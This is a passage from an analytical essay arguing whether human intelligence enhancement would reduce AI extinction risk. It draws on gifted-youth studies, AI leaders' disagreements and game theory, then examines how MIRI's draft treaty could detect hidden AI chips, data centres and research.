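The first line of argument is doubtful when the danger comes from AI. If everyone lost 15 IQ points, the share of people with an IQ above 145 would fall from about one in 740 to one in 32,000. Such a world would be worse at dealing with pandemics, and perhaps at avoiding wars, but would also have far fewer people who could design advanced chips or invent new training methods. It might take centuries longer to build a dangerous AI. People who believe this pass the reversal test, because they think less intelligence would be safer, at least as far as AI is concerned, and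 so can consistently fear that more would be worse.

Others might defend the present level of human intelligence itself, and *HIA and X-risk part 2* gives a reason to. Laws, schools and ways of persuading people have developed around the current range of ability. Society would be worse at convincing much more intelligent people that AI is dangerous, noticing when they were lying or mistaken, and giving them a decent place in the world. Conflict over enhancement could also distract governments from AI altogether.

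This is a better argument for gradual change than for no change, because institutions can adapt if they have time. It also assumes that present institutions are handling AI well enough to be worth protecting, which tsvibt's opponents on enhancement often don't believe either. Still, the test can only shift the burden of proof. It compares whole populations at different levels of intelligence, and a population could become safer on average while its most able members went to work for AI companies.

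### Large projects and theoretical work

*HIA and X-risk part 2* places AI research on a rough spectrum from "Red" to "Blue". Red research consists of large, visible projects that use big training runs to scale up ideas that already work to some extent. Blue research is speculative theoretical work that people can do with ordinary computers and a lot of discussion. At any given time, a Red project is more likely to set off an intelligence explosion, but Blue research has more influence on how soon AGI arrives in the long run because it supplies the ideas for later attempts.

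Extra intelligence would probably speed up theoretical work more than large projects, because theoretical work needs difficult ideas, while large projects also need chips, electricity and money. Very able people also tend to enjoy ambitious technical puzzles they can work on alone. Many small groups now do this research separately, and a few hard insights might let them combine their efforts. Regulators would have great trouble controlling these groups, because theoretical research needs no large data centre and is hard even to define.

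Large AI projects would attract enhanced people with money and status. These projects have grown quickly despite years of public warnings, so a child who grows up hearing about both the danger and the salaries may well take the job. The companies could also actively recruit enhanced people, and would probably be better at it than most of their opponents. Enhancement might speed up large projects before any enhanced person joined one. Researchers would have a reason to finish first if they expected more capable people to replace them or shut down their work. A government would have the same reason if it saw a rival country enhancing its population and refusing to share the method.

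The worry about theoretical work is most serious in the cases where enhancement could matter. Enhanced children will probably grow up in time only if ordinary people have already imposed a halt, or if AGI needs ideas that nobody has had yet. In the first case, they would only have to support the existing halt. In the second, the lack of those ideas would be the main thing keeping everyone safe, and enhanced people would be the best at finding them.

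### Why alignment might gain less

Enhanced people could also speed up alignment research, but *HIA and X-risk part 2* gives several reasons why alignment would gain less than other AI research. Researchers who want a more capable model can try many changes and quickly see which ones work. A new training method often works with many kinds of model and data, so one success leads to others, and separate teams can pursue them at the same time.

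Alignment researchers may not encounter their worst problems until somebody builds a machine too dangerous to experiment on. They often make progress by learning why a promising approach must fail, and a newcomer who hasn't learned all these reasons will probably waste time on a hopeless one. tsvibt tentatively compares this to P versus NP, the computer science question of whether every problem with easily checked answers is also easy to solve, where researchers have proved that whole families of strategies can't settle the question. Alignment also depends more on patience, humility and a willingness to look for flaws in one's own ideas, and people with high IQs don't reliably have these.

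A formula that engineers use for computers, Amdahl's law, shows how much this could matter. If extra intelligence makes a share s of the work go k times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Suppose that enhanced people think through problems five times as fast. If this speeds up 90 percent of the work on AI capabilities, that work as a whole goes about 3.6 times as fast. If it speeds up only half of alignment research, alignment goes about 1.7 times as fast. Now suppose that without enhancement, alignment would take 30 years and a dangerous AI would take 40. With enhancement, alignment takes 18 years and the dangerous AI takes about 11, so an outcome that would have been safe becomes fatal because the AI arrives before alignment is solved.

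These numbers are invented, and the order wouldn't change if the two shares were closer together. Many alignment researchers do learn from experiments on existing models, and if those lessons carry over to more powerful ones, the gap may be small. The kind of enhancement also matters. tsvibt thinks alignment mainly needs more extremely intelligent people, while capability research can also use large numbers of moderately clever ones. A programme that produced a thousand people at seven standard deviations above average would therefore be more likely to help alignment than one that gave a whole generation a few extra IQ points.

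Speeding up alignment and capability research by the same factor might not be enough, because if capability research is already ahead, the bad outcome would only come sooner. And anyone who hoped to use an aligned AI to stop the dangerous ones would first have to make much of the same progress in capabilities.

### What very able people do now

The best long-term evidence on exceptional ability comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which has followed gifted American children since the early 1970s. *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females Four Decades Later* (Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, 2014) covers 1,650 people whom the study identified at age 13 as being in the top 1 percent for mathematical ability. By about the age of 50, 4.1 percent of them had tenure at a major research university, 2.3 percent were top executives at well-known companies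 and 2.4 percent were lawyers at major firms or organisations. Together they held 681 patents. Earlier comparisons within the study found that ability still made a difference within the top 1 percent. The top quarter had about twice the bottom quarter's rate of doctorates and patents, and roughly six times its rate of tenure at leading universities.

So greater ability led to more success in careers that society already rewards. The people studied chose their careers before AI seemed important, and almost all of them were far below the level of ability tsvibt has in mind, so we can't infer from the study what an enhanced person would think of AI. But it contains no evidence that exceptionally able people tend to give up ordinary ambitions to protect the world from a technology. If AI companies offer the best careers when enhanced people enter the workforce, many will probably work for them.

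Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has written about AI risk for many years, makes a related objection in the comments on *HIA and X-risk part 2*. If IQ follows the usual bell curve worldwide, around 11 million people have an IQ above 145. Almost none of them, including Dai's example, the mathematician Terence Tao, are trying to reduce the danger from AI. Ten years ago one could suppose they had never thought about it, but AI is now constantly in the news. Dai concludes that intelligence does surprisingly little for strategic competence, the ability to recognise what matters most and act on it. Enhancement might then give humanity more and harder strategic problems without making it any better at solving them.

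Another commenter pointed out that 11 million is too high, because test-makers set the average IQ of 100 in rich, healthy countries. With a world average of 90, the number would be about one million, which is still far more than the few people who work on AI risk.

tsvibt, who is still thinking the question over, replies that strategic competence needs high intelligence together with other traits that nobody has identified. People who have those traits would achieve a lot more with a higher IQ. For people who lack them, intelligence can make up some of the difference, but only at a poor rate and with the right ideas around them. On this view, enhancement would still produce more good strategists, because some of the enhanced children would happen to have the other traits. It wouldn't make good strategists of most of them.

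Suppose one person in 10,000 has the traits needed to make full use of enhanced intelligence. A million enhanced people would include about a hundred with those traits, while a thousand would probably include none. This is a strong reason to want many enhanced people, but most of them would be free to do something else, including building AI.

In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, Dai treats the fact that many people don't refuse to work on AI capabilities as a sign of strategic incompetence. A commenter gives a more hopeful explanation, that plenty of people already realise building superintelligence now is a bad idea but can't coordinate the world. Both explanations are probably true of some people. A researcher who is worried but sees no way to help may reasonably go back to mathematics, and would then look just like one who isn't worried.

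Skilled thinkers don't reliably agree about AI, even when someone pays them to debate it. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, to debate the chance of human extinction. Its report, *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), gives the specialists' median estimate of extinction caused by AI by 2100 as 3 percent and the superforecasters' as 0.38 percent. Months of discussion barely brought the two groups closer. The superforecasters underestimated AI progress over the next few years more than the specialists did, which casts some doubt on their lower figure but doesn't settle the question about extinction.

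### How people closest to AI divided

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on the methods behind modern AI. Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI could wipe out humanity, while LeCun has repeatedly dismissed the idea. All three know the technology extremely well, so it is hard to attribute their disagreement to one of them not being clever enough to follow the argument.

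People inside the leading companies have also disagreed. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority. He continued to run the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, now of the AI Futures Project, resigned from OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on aligning superintelligent machines, left in May 2024, complaining that safety had come second to "shiny products". He then joined Anthropic, a rival building similar models.

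Altman and Kokotajlo both said publicly that extinction was a serious risk, yet Kokotajlo left OpenAI and Altman kept running it. Fear of AI evidently doesn't always lead people to stop building it. Those who stay may believe that they will make the result safer or that a less careful person would replace them, while those who leave may believe that their presence makes a reckless company look responsible. More intelligence might help them judge which effect is larger, but nobody can observe what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

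Staff at AI companies aren't a representative sample of able people, because those who were most worried may never have applied. But enhanced people would have to persuade these staff, and a strong sense of danger hasn't led them to leave en masse.

Wanting some regulation is also much easier than wanting a halt. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that AI could bring catastrophe on civilisation, but he wants to begin with laws that require companies to be open about what they do. He argues that openness would provide the evidence for stricter rules, while rules that are too detailed too early could become "safety theater". Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* argues that these proposals are far too mild for the dangers he describes. An enhanced person might likewise be very worried about AI and still oppose stopping it.

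### Reasons to go on building

An enhanced person might want AI because it could cure diseases or greatly lengthen life. Suppose a successful superintelligence would give everyone alive 200 more years, a failed one would kill everyone at once, and launching it now has a 20 percent chance of failure. A healthy twenty-year-old could then expect 0.8 × 200 = 160 more years if it is launched now, and about 60 if it never is. A purely selfish twenty-year-old would therefore launch it as long as the chance of failure was below 70 percent.

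A temporary halt changes the answer for young people. Suppose that waiting 20 years would reduce the chance of failure to 5 percent. A twenty-year-old has about a 98 percent chance of living that long and can expect roughly 206 more years of life by waiting (20 + 0.98 × 0.95 × 200), so waiting is clearly better for them. But a 75-year-old with a 15 percent chance of reaching 95 can expect only about 40 more years by waiting, compared with 160 from an immediate launch.

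The first enhanced adults would all be young, so they would have a selfish reason to be patient that many of today's politicians and executives lack. The same self-interest would lead them to oppose a permanent halt, or a temporary one that kept being extended as they grew old. People who care about later generations will accept a much longer wait, since extinction would also prevent every life that might have followed. If enhanced people could cure the diseases they hoped AI would cure, everyone would lose less by waiting, which is a better version of tsvibt's argument from abundance.

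Others may want to build a safe machine before somebody else builds a dangerous one. The founders of OpenAI were worried about dangerous AI when they started the company in 2015, and people who left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021 with the aim of doing the work more safely. Both groups understood the danger earlier than most people and responded by entering the race. Enhanced people would have more reason than anyone to trust their own ability. *HIA and X-risk part 2* warns that being the cleverest people alive could make them overconfident about AI and less willing to take advice. They might also persuade society to trust them when it shouldn't. A close community of enhanced people could make this worse, because its members might all make the same mistake. (They might also seize power, which is a separate danger.)

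The plan encourages this motive. Its supporters hope that enhanced people will solve alignment, and someone who appears to have solved it has good reason to build the machine. The halt will have served its purpose if the solution is correct, but the person best able to find an error in it may be the one who made the error.

Fear of rivals can also keep people building when they would prefer that everybody stopped. *Introducing Plan A* describes a scenario in which the American government realises that it can't control an approaching intelligence explosion, but its analysts insist that if the United States slows down alone, China will carry on and gain a dangerous advantage. In the scenario, the two countries solve this problem by adopting a set of rules together.

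Game theorists call a situation like this a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, and one who waits for the stag while the others chase hares goes hungry. Suppose two countries each value a joint halt at 10 points and stopping alone at 0. Racing to build AI is worth 4 if the other country races too, and 6 if the other stops. If p is the probability that the other country stops, stopping is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 4 + 2p, so stopping is better only when p is more than one half. A more intelligent leader would also race if trust were low. Enhanced people could help by finding ways for each country to check what the other was doing, but until they succeeded, even those who most wanted a halt might keep working on AI.

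### Intelligence without better character

*The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement and the Urgent Imperative to Enhance the Moral Character of Humanity*, a 2008 paper by the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, argues that making people more intelligent without making them morally better would be dangerous. It is much easier to do great harm than equally great good. One person can kill many others in a moment but can rarely save as many. As science advances, small groups can obtain weapons that once only states could make, so even a tiny proportion of malicious people becomes a serious threat. Cognitive enhancement would speed up science and give more people the ability to use it for harm. Persson and Savulescu therefore wanted research into moral enhancement, which would use biological methods to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice.

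The argument was mainly about people who want to do harm. Most people who build AI don't, but the argument also covers people who are merely reckless. *HIA and X-risk part 2* compares enhancement that raises only IQ to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control. It adds that parents who chose an unproven technology for their children might be unusually ready to ignore warnings, and might pass this attitude on. Laboratories would raise IQ first because they can measure it, and nobody has a comparable test for wisdom.

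tsvibt begins from the same belief that harm is easier than good, and reaches the opposite conclusion. If good outcomes need more understanding than bad ones, then extra intelligence should help the good ones more. A person with a knife can already injure a patient, and only a surgeon's knowledge makes it possible to help. AI is a poor fit for this argument. It works best when the harmful act is already within everyone's reach, as with the knife. Nobody has yet managed to build a superintelligent machine, so extra understanding could be what finally makes the harm possible.

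In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011), the philosopher John Harris replied to Persson and Savulescu that much wrongdoing comes from false beliefs and bad reasoning, so cognitive enhancement is itself a kind of moral enhancement. He added that changing people's feelings directly might make some wrongs impossible for them to choose, and he sees little virtue in doing right without the freedom to do wrong. tsvibt answers the worry about wisdom similarly, arguing that good judgement and persuading a society to adopt better values are both difficult mental tasks, so more brainpower should help with both. The argument that better thinking improves behaviour is a good one where people do harm because they have misunderstood something, but it is less convincing for an AI researcher who understands the risk and accepts it for money, fame or a chance of living much longer.

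Riccardo Zucco, another participant in the debate over *New cause area*, suggested that a charity could offer free cognitive enhancement to people who also agreed to moral enhancement. Zucco recognised that somebody would have to decide what counts as moral improvement. tsvibt thinks personality is significantly harder to predict from genes than intelligence is, which would make moral enhancement difficult in practice. tsvibt would also oppose any work on a genetic score for obedience, although a government that wanted enhanced people to enforce its policies might find one very attractive.

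Selecting for intelligence alone could also change people's temperament. When a commenter worried that it would produce unhappy and uncooperative people, tsvibt quoted a large genetic study by Savage and colleagues (2018). The study reported genetic correlations, which measure how far the same variants affect two traits, on a scale from −1 to 1. Intelligence had a correlation of −0.36 with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, −0.27 with symptoms of depression and +0.25 with autism. Most of this is reassuring, and parents could select against risks they wanted to avoid. But even weak correlations can have large effects when the change in intelligence is very large. If the correlation with autism held at such extremes, raising the genetic component of intelligence by seven standard deviations would raise the genetic tendency to autism by 1.75 standard deviations, and nobody knows how such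 people would feel about AI.

Even successful moral enhancement might not make people want a halt. A more compassionate person would care more about the billions who might die if AI went wrong, but also about the patients who will die this year of diseases that AI might cure. Persson and Savulescu's altruists could disagree about AI, as kind people do now, because they differ about how likely each outcome is.

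## How dangerous AI work could be found

If some enhanced people grow up in time and want a halt, they will still have to find the work they want to stop, including any that its owners are hiding. Nobody can tell from a distance what a computer program is learning. But a large AI project needs expensive chips, a lot of electricity, a building with powerful cooling and people with rare skills, and each of these leaves traces.

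An inspector could follow chips from the factory to the buyer, ask electricity companies about their largest customers and search satellite pictures for new buildings. Scientific journals might show that a group of well-known researchers had stopped publishing. Someone inside a secret project might also reveal it. Nearly all of these methods work better on large projects than on small ones, so their success depends largely on how small a dangerous project can be.

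### Counting the chips

Chips are the easiest thing to track because few companies can make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, produces about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that nobody could secretly build a factory for leading AI chips today, because it would be too large and complicated to hide.

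Even researchers without access to official records can roughly count the world's AI chips. Epoch AI adds up sales from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports, and gives the total in H100-equivalents, so a chip twice as fast as an Nvidia H100 counts as two. In January 2026, its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* gives a newer estimate of about 20 million sold by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were already running.

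Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of this computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone owned about a quarter of the total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips or computers they rent abroad.

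This concentration would help an inspector who had power over those five companies, but the owner of a chip often isn't its user. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their chips. The median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents for the five leading AI developers at the end of 2025, less than 40 percent of the computing capacity then running. An inspector who found a building full of chips would still have to work out who was using them and what for.

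Public counts are also too rough to reveal a small theft or a secret purchase. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could link 15.7 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents to a particular company. They think further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that the true sales figure for most kinds of chip could be about 1.5 times higher or lower than the estimate. Ten thousand missing H100-equivalents would be 0.05 percent of the total. Governments with access to factory records could count far more accurately, at least for new chips.

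### MIRI's draft agreement

In November 2025 the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a complete draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The team wants the United States and China to lead it, since most leading AI developers are in those two countries.

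The treaty would ban anyone from training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about three times that much. For a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to hand over the code and data beforehand, use only methods from an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. The drafters would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they limit compute instead.

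The draft sets a separate cap of 10²³ FLOP on post-training, which includes any further training of an existing model. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers had published the weights of many of them. Inspectors couldn't recall the published weights, but they could try to prevent anyone from improving those models very much.

To make these limits enforceable, governments would require anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place, or in one fast network, to declare the chips and keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. The owners could retain ownership of their chips and use them remotely.

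Finding the existing chips would begin with compulsory declarations. Officials would check these against manufacturers' sales records, satellite pictures and electricity use, interview the technicians who build and maintain data centres, and inspect suspicious sites. The treaty text gives countries 120 days to finish this work, but an appendix sets out a longer schedule. Authorities are expected to be monitoring every site above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, every site above 1,000 by day 10 and every site above 100 by day 100, with two years allowed for the rest.

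Inspectors would track new chips from the factory until they were installed in a monitored building, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Inside the buildings, inspectors would use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared jobs to see whether the results matched. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slower cables could prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Once a violation is found, the draft also allows sanctions and, as a last resort, force.

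### What a small site could do

If training achieves half of an H100's 10¹⁵ operations a second, sixteen of these chips together perform

16 × 0.5 × 10¹⁵ = 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second

At this rate, 10²⁴ FLOP takes 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds, or almost four years. Scher and colleagues get two years because they assume training uses 8-bit numbers, which an H100 can process twice as fast. Either way, a site small enough to escape the hardware rule would take years to exceed the main cap.

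Sixteen chips, which their owner would not have to declare, could break the cap on improving existing models much faster. They would reach 10²³ FLOP in under five months, or in about ten weeks with 8-bit numbers. If a few months of extra training could make an open-weight model dangerous, this part of the draft would depend mostly on people obeying the law.

Larger hidden sites would be even faster. The times below are again based on 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for each H100-equivalent, and the power figures are approximate.

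| H100-equivalents | Power | Time to 10²³ FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Visible cooling equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 kW | 145 days | 4 years | Nothing unusual |
| 100 | 100 kW | 23 days | 7.6 months | Nothing unusual |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 2.3 days | 23 days | Like a hospital's |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 5.6 hours | 2.3 days | Large and distinctive |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 33 minutes | 5.6 hours | Very hard to miss |

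A stricter cap is harder to enforce, because a violator needs fewer chips to break it. Koopmanschap and Barten list two other proposals that would ban training only above 10²⁷ FLOP. Breaking that rule within a year would take about 63,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 63 for MIRI's. But the looser rule allows training runs a thousand times larger than MIRI's does, so it would be no use if MIRI is right about which models are dangerous.

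### When a site becomes too small to see

Large data centres are fairly easy to find. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimated that its public database covered 46 percent of the AI computing power in use worldwide, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. Epoch AI's researchers look for rows of cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation beside the same building. After reading in the *New York Times* that Amazon was building in Mississippi, they searched satellite pictures of one county, noticed a large cleared area, and recognised the buildings because they looked like an Amazon data centre in Indiana.

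Cooling equipment also shows roughly how much computing a building can hold. At a Google site in Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, measured their fans and calculated a capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly what a permit document stated. But they once wrongly estimated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft site because they had mistaken one kind of cooler for another.

Epoch AI concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, mostly in the United States, and it has no spies or legal powers. A determined government should be able to find a good deal more than 46 percent.

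Data centres become harder to spot below about 10 MW, enough for 10,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a site of that size usually needs large water-cooled equipment, which looks odd beside such a small building. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 would fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. In one test, a program that looks for data centres in satellite pictures found every site above 10 MW and missed all four of the smaller ones. Four is a tiny sample, but the differences in cooling make the result believable.

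Electricity records are also less useful for finding small AI data centres than large ones. AI data centres draw power steadily day and night, whereas most businesses use much less at night. There are probably between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. Above 0.1 MW there are 10,000 to 30,000, along with millions of ordinary businesses that use as much electricity. Chips are also becoming more efficient. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the improvement at about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, 10 MW would support about ten times as much computing after five years.

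All of this assumes that the owner isn't trying to hide. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult. Ten thousand H100-equivalents could reach 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times MIRI's cap, in less than eight months. Only a government or a very rich company could attempt this, but they also have the most reason to try. MIRI's drafters think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China already, so large numbers of chips can escape official notice.

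Some methods depend less on the size of the site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that informants, and records of who has had custody of each chip, could expose a project even if its owners had split it among small clusters. If governments tracked every new chip, custody records would also limit hidden sites to the chips they had when the agreement began. AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years, so a secret stockpile would gradually become less useful unless better training methods made up for its age. The search for existing chips would therefore matter most in the first years of a halt, long before a child conceived when it began was old enough to help.

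### Watching the researchers

The MIRI draft restricts research as well as hardware, because a better training method can produce the same abilities with less compute. The research restrictions cover ways of making general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training across many scattered sites, better AI chips, and approaches to AI other than machine learning. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

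Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, and that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff. The head of one Amazon laboratory said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust to build a leading model with an enormous budget. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. The draft suggests interviewing the relevant people, keeping track of where they work and placing auditors in some organisations. These measures would seriously intrude on the lives of people who had done nothing wrong. The draft also cites a gentler precedent, a centre set up in 1994 that kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs.

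Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, reviews 28 ways to check that people are obeying such rules, and expects informants and ordinary intelligence work to be the best ways of finding secret projects. Governments could pay informants and offer asylum to their families. The American financial regulator already gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Some staff on a secret AI project might be especially willing to inform, because they might come to fear that the project would kill them.

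But a research project can be very small. Scher cites a study of the technical advances behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. Researchers had developed about half of them using fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, which is half the number anyone could keep undeclared under MIRI's rules. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size.

Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so an ambitious researcher eventually needs a bigger computer. If that computer is in a monitored building, inspectors can check the training code for unfamiliar methods. A secret discovery would then be difficult to use except at a secret site, although inspections would still miss purely theoretical work.

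A more serious problem is that AI can now do some of the research. MIRI's drafters judged in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously good enough at research to bring superintelligence much closer. METR's later evidence that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic makes this judgement look out of date. A secret project with a capable model and enough chips would need fewer people, so it would have fewer potential informants. Inspectors would also have to watch what finished models were doing, which the drafters consider much harder than spotting the training of new ones. However, Scher thinks people will object less to constant surveillance of an AI than of a human researcher.

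### What one missed site would mean

Suppose there are 100 hidden sites and inspectors have a 99 percent chance of finding each one. The chance of finding them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of finding them all, the inspectors would need about a 99.9 percent chance of finding each one.

This is fatal only if a single site is enough to do the damage. If a dangerous project needed the chips from at least five of the sites, the inspectors would have to miss five, which has about a 0.3 percent chance of happening. Needing several sites seems the more realistic case at present for sites with 16 chips each, since one of them would take years to train even a model at MIRI's cap. For sites with 10,000 chips, missing one could be a disaster. An inspector with limited time should therefore worry much more about the few large sites that a government might be hiding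 than about small clusters in garages.

The calculation also assumes that the inspectors learn nothing about the other sites from finding one. If one government had hidden all 100 in the same way, a method that missed one would probably miss many. But a single informant with a list of addresses could expose every site at once.

The chance of finding a project also depends on how long it runs. If inspectors have a 20 percent chance of discovering a given site in any year, a project that needs four years has a 41 percent chance of finishing undetected, and one that needs 23 days has a chance of nearly 99 percent. Small sites are harder to find, but they take longer to do the work, so inspectors have more time to find them. A large site could finish before anyone had arranged a visit.

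Even imperfect inspections can discourage people. Investors won't want to fund a laboratory that has a good chance of ending in a prison sentence, and most researchers would rather do something legal. Scher guesses that a ban would reduce the effort going into leading AI research to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level. He calls this speculative, and it would depend on how seriously people took the threat of punishment. But a government that ordered its own scientists to break the rules could promise not to punish them.

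### What greater intelligence would add

A very intelligent investigator would be better at drawing conclusions from scattered evidence. If ten of 20,000 possible buildings contain a hidden AI site, the chance that a particular building is one of them starts at 1 in 2,000. A clue that is ten times as common at hidden sites as elsewhere raises this to about 1 in 200. Three such clues, if independent, raise it to about 1 in 3. The clues might be a planning application, an order for cooling equipment and a researcher who has moved to a small town for no obvious reason. An ordinary official could have records of all three in different files and never connect them.

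But if a hidden site and a bakery look the same in every available record, then each clue is equally common at both, and the chance stays at 1 in 2,000 however clever the investigator is.

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He correctly inferred that there was a secret bomb project and wrote to Stalin about it. But he couldn't infer how to build the bomb from the missing papers, and the Soviet Union got much of that information from spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs.

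Sometimes the evidence is already available and nobody has looked at it carefully enough. In 2021 the American researcher Decker Eveleth found about 120 missile silos under construction in the Chinese desert by searching commercial satellite pictures. According to Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program*, the pictures came from Planet, a company that claims to photograph all the land on Earth every day. The search took knowledge and patience, but not superhuman intelligence. Software can do much of the patient searching, and inspectors could still use it under a halt that allowed people to go on using existing AI. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* proposes combining scattered records to find hidden data centres, much as investigators do to catch money launderers, and ordinary people could start on that now.

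Enhanced people might help most with judging research. Scher points out that the later effects of a research project are inherently hard to predict, but an exceptionally able reviewer might see that a harmless-looking method would make training much cheaper, or recognise a banned technique in code written to disguise it. Rules could also be narrower, because reviewers who understood the work could permit more of it. Enhanced people could be less useful in interviews, where spotting a liar may depend more on experience than on reasoning, and informants would still want money and protection.

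Enhanced engineers could also design better monitoring equipment. MIRI accepts an estimate of two to five years to develop chips that could report reliably on their own use even if a skilled government tried to interfere. Enhanced engineers might do it sooner, but companies would still have to manufacture the chips and replace the old ones. Some enhanced people may also be working for those hiding dangerous AI work, and they would be just as good at finding ways to avoid attention.

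Intelligence helps least with getting inspectors into sites that are closed to them. The MIRI draft allows at most 20 short-notice inspections a year in each country, and each one needs the agreement of every member of an executive council that would at first consist of the United States and China. As written, the draft would let either country veto an inspection of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives governments no such right of refusal, but no country has ever used it to demand a short-notice inspection.

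With so few inspections, false alarms can delay the discovery of real sites by years. Suppose that inspectors screen the same 20,000 buildings with a method that detects 99 percent of hidden sites and wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent ones. They would have about 210 suspects, of which about ten would be real. If all the suspects were in one country, visiting them at 20 a year would take more than ten years. If better reasoning cut the false alarm rate to 0.1 percent, inspectors would have only about 30 suspects and could visit them all in a year and a half, if the government let them in.

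## How intelligence could gain power and shut projects down

Even after a hidden data centre is found, somebody has to make the owner switch it off. That takes courts and police, control of the chip supply or, if the owner is a foreign government, possibly an army. An enhanced person would start with none of these and would have to get them from people who might not want to hand them over.

### Routes to power

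The quickest route would be to advise someone who already has power. That takes access and trust, and the ruler can still say no. Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, both succeeded and failed at this. In 1939 he wrote the letter that Albert Einstein signed, encouraging President Roosevelt to start building an atomic bomb. *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (Nuclear Museum, 2016) calls him instrumental in starting the Manhattan Project. In July 1945 about 70 scientists signed his petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first refused detailed terms of surrender. It didn't reach Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima. Szilard was no less clever in 1945, but he was now asking a president to hold back a weapon instead of offering him one. Someone advising a halt to AI would also be asking rulers to give something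 up.

Winning office would bring some power directly. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) compared Swedish politicians with the rest of the population, using tests that the armed forces gave to nearly all young men. Mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above average for intelligence and members of parliament 0.84, equivalent to IQs of about 110 and 113. Psychologists also interviewed the recruits to judge their leadership potential, including social maturity and emotional stability, and mayors scored 0.7 standard deviations above average on this. Academic economists and political scientists were more intelligent than the politicians but had some of the lowest leadership scores of any group.

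These figures describe people who won office, so we can't infer from them how a genius who really wanted office would do. But they suggest that a candidate doesn't need exceptional intelligence, and that other things, including time, matter a lot. Of the members of parliament elected in Sweden in 2010, 72 percent had previously won a municipal council seat for the same party.

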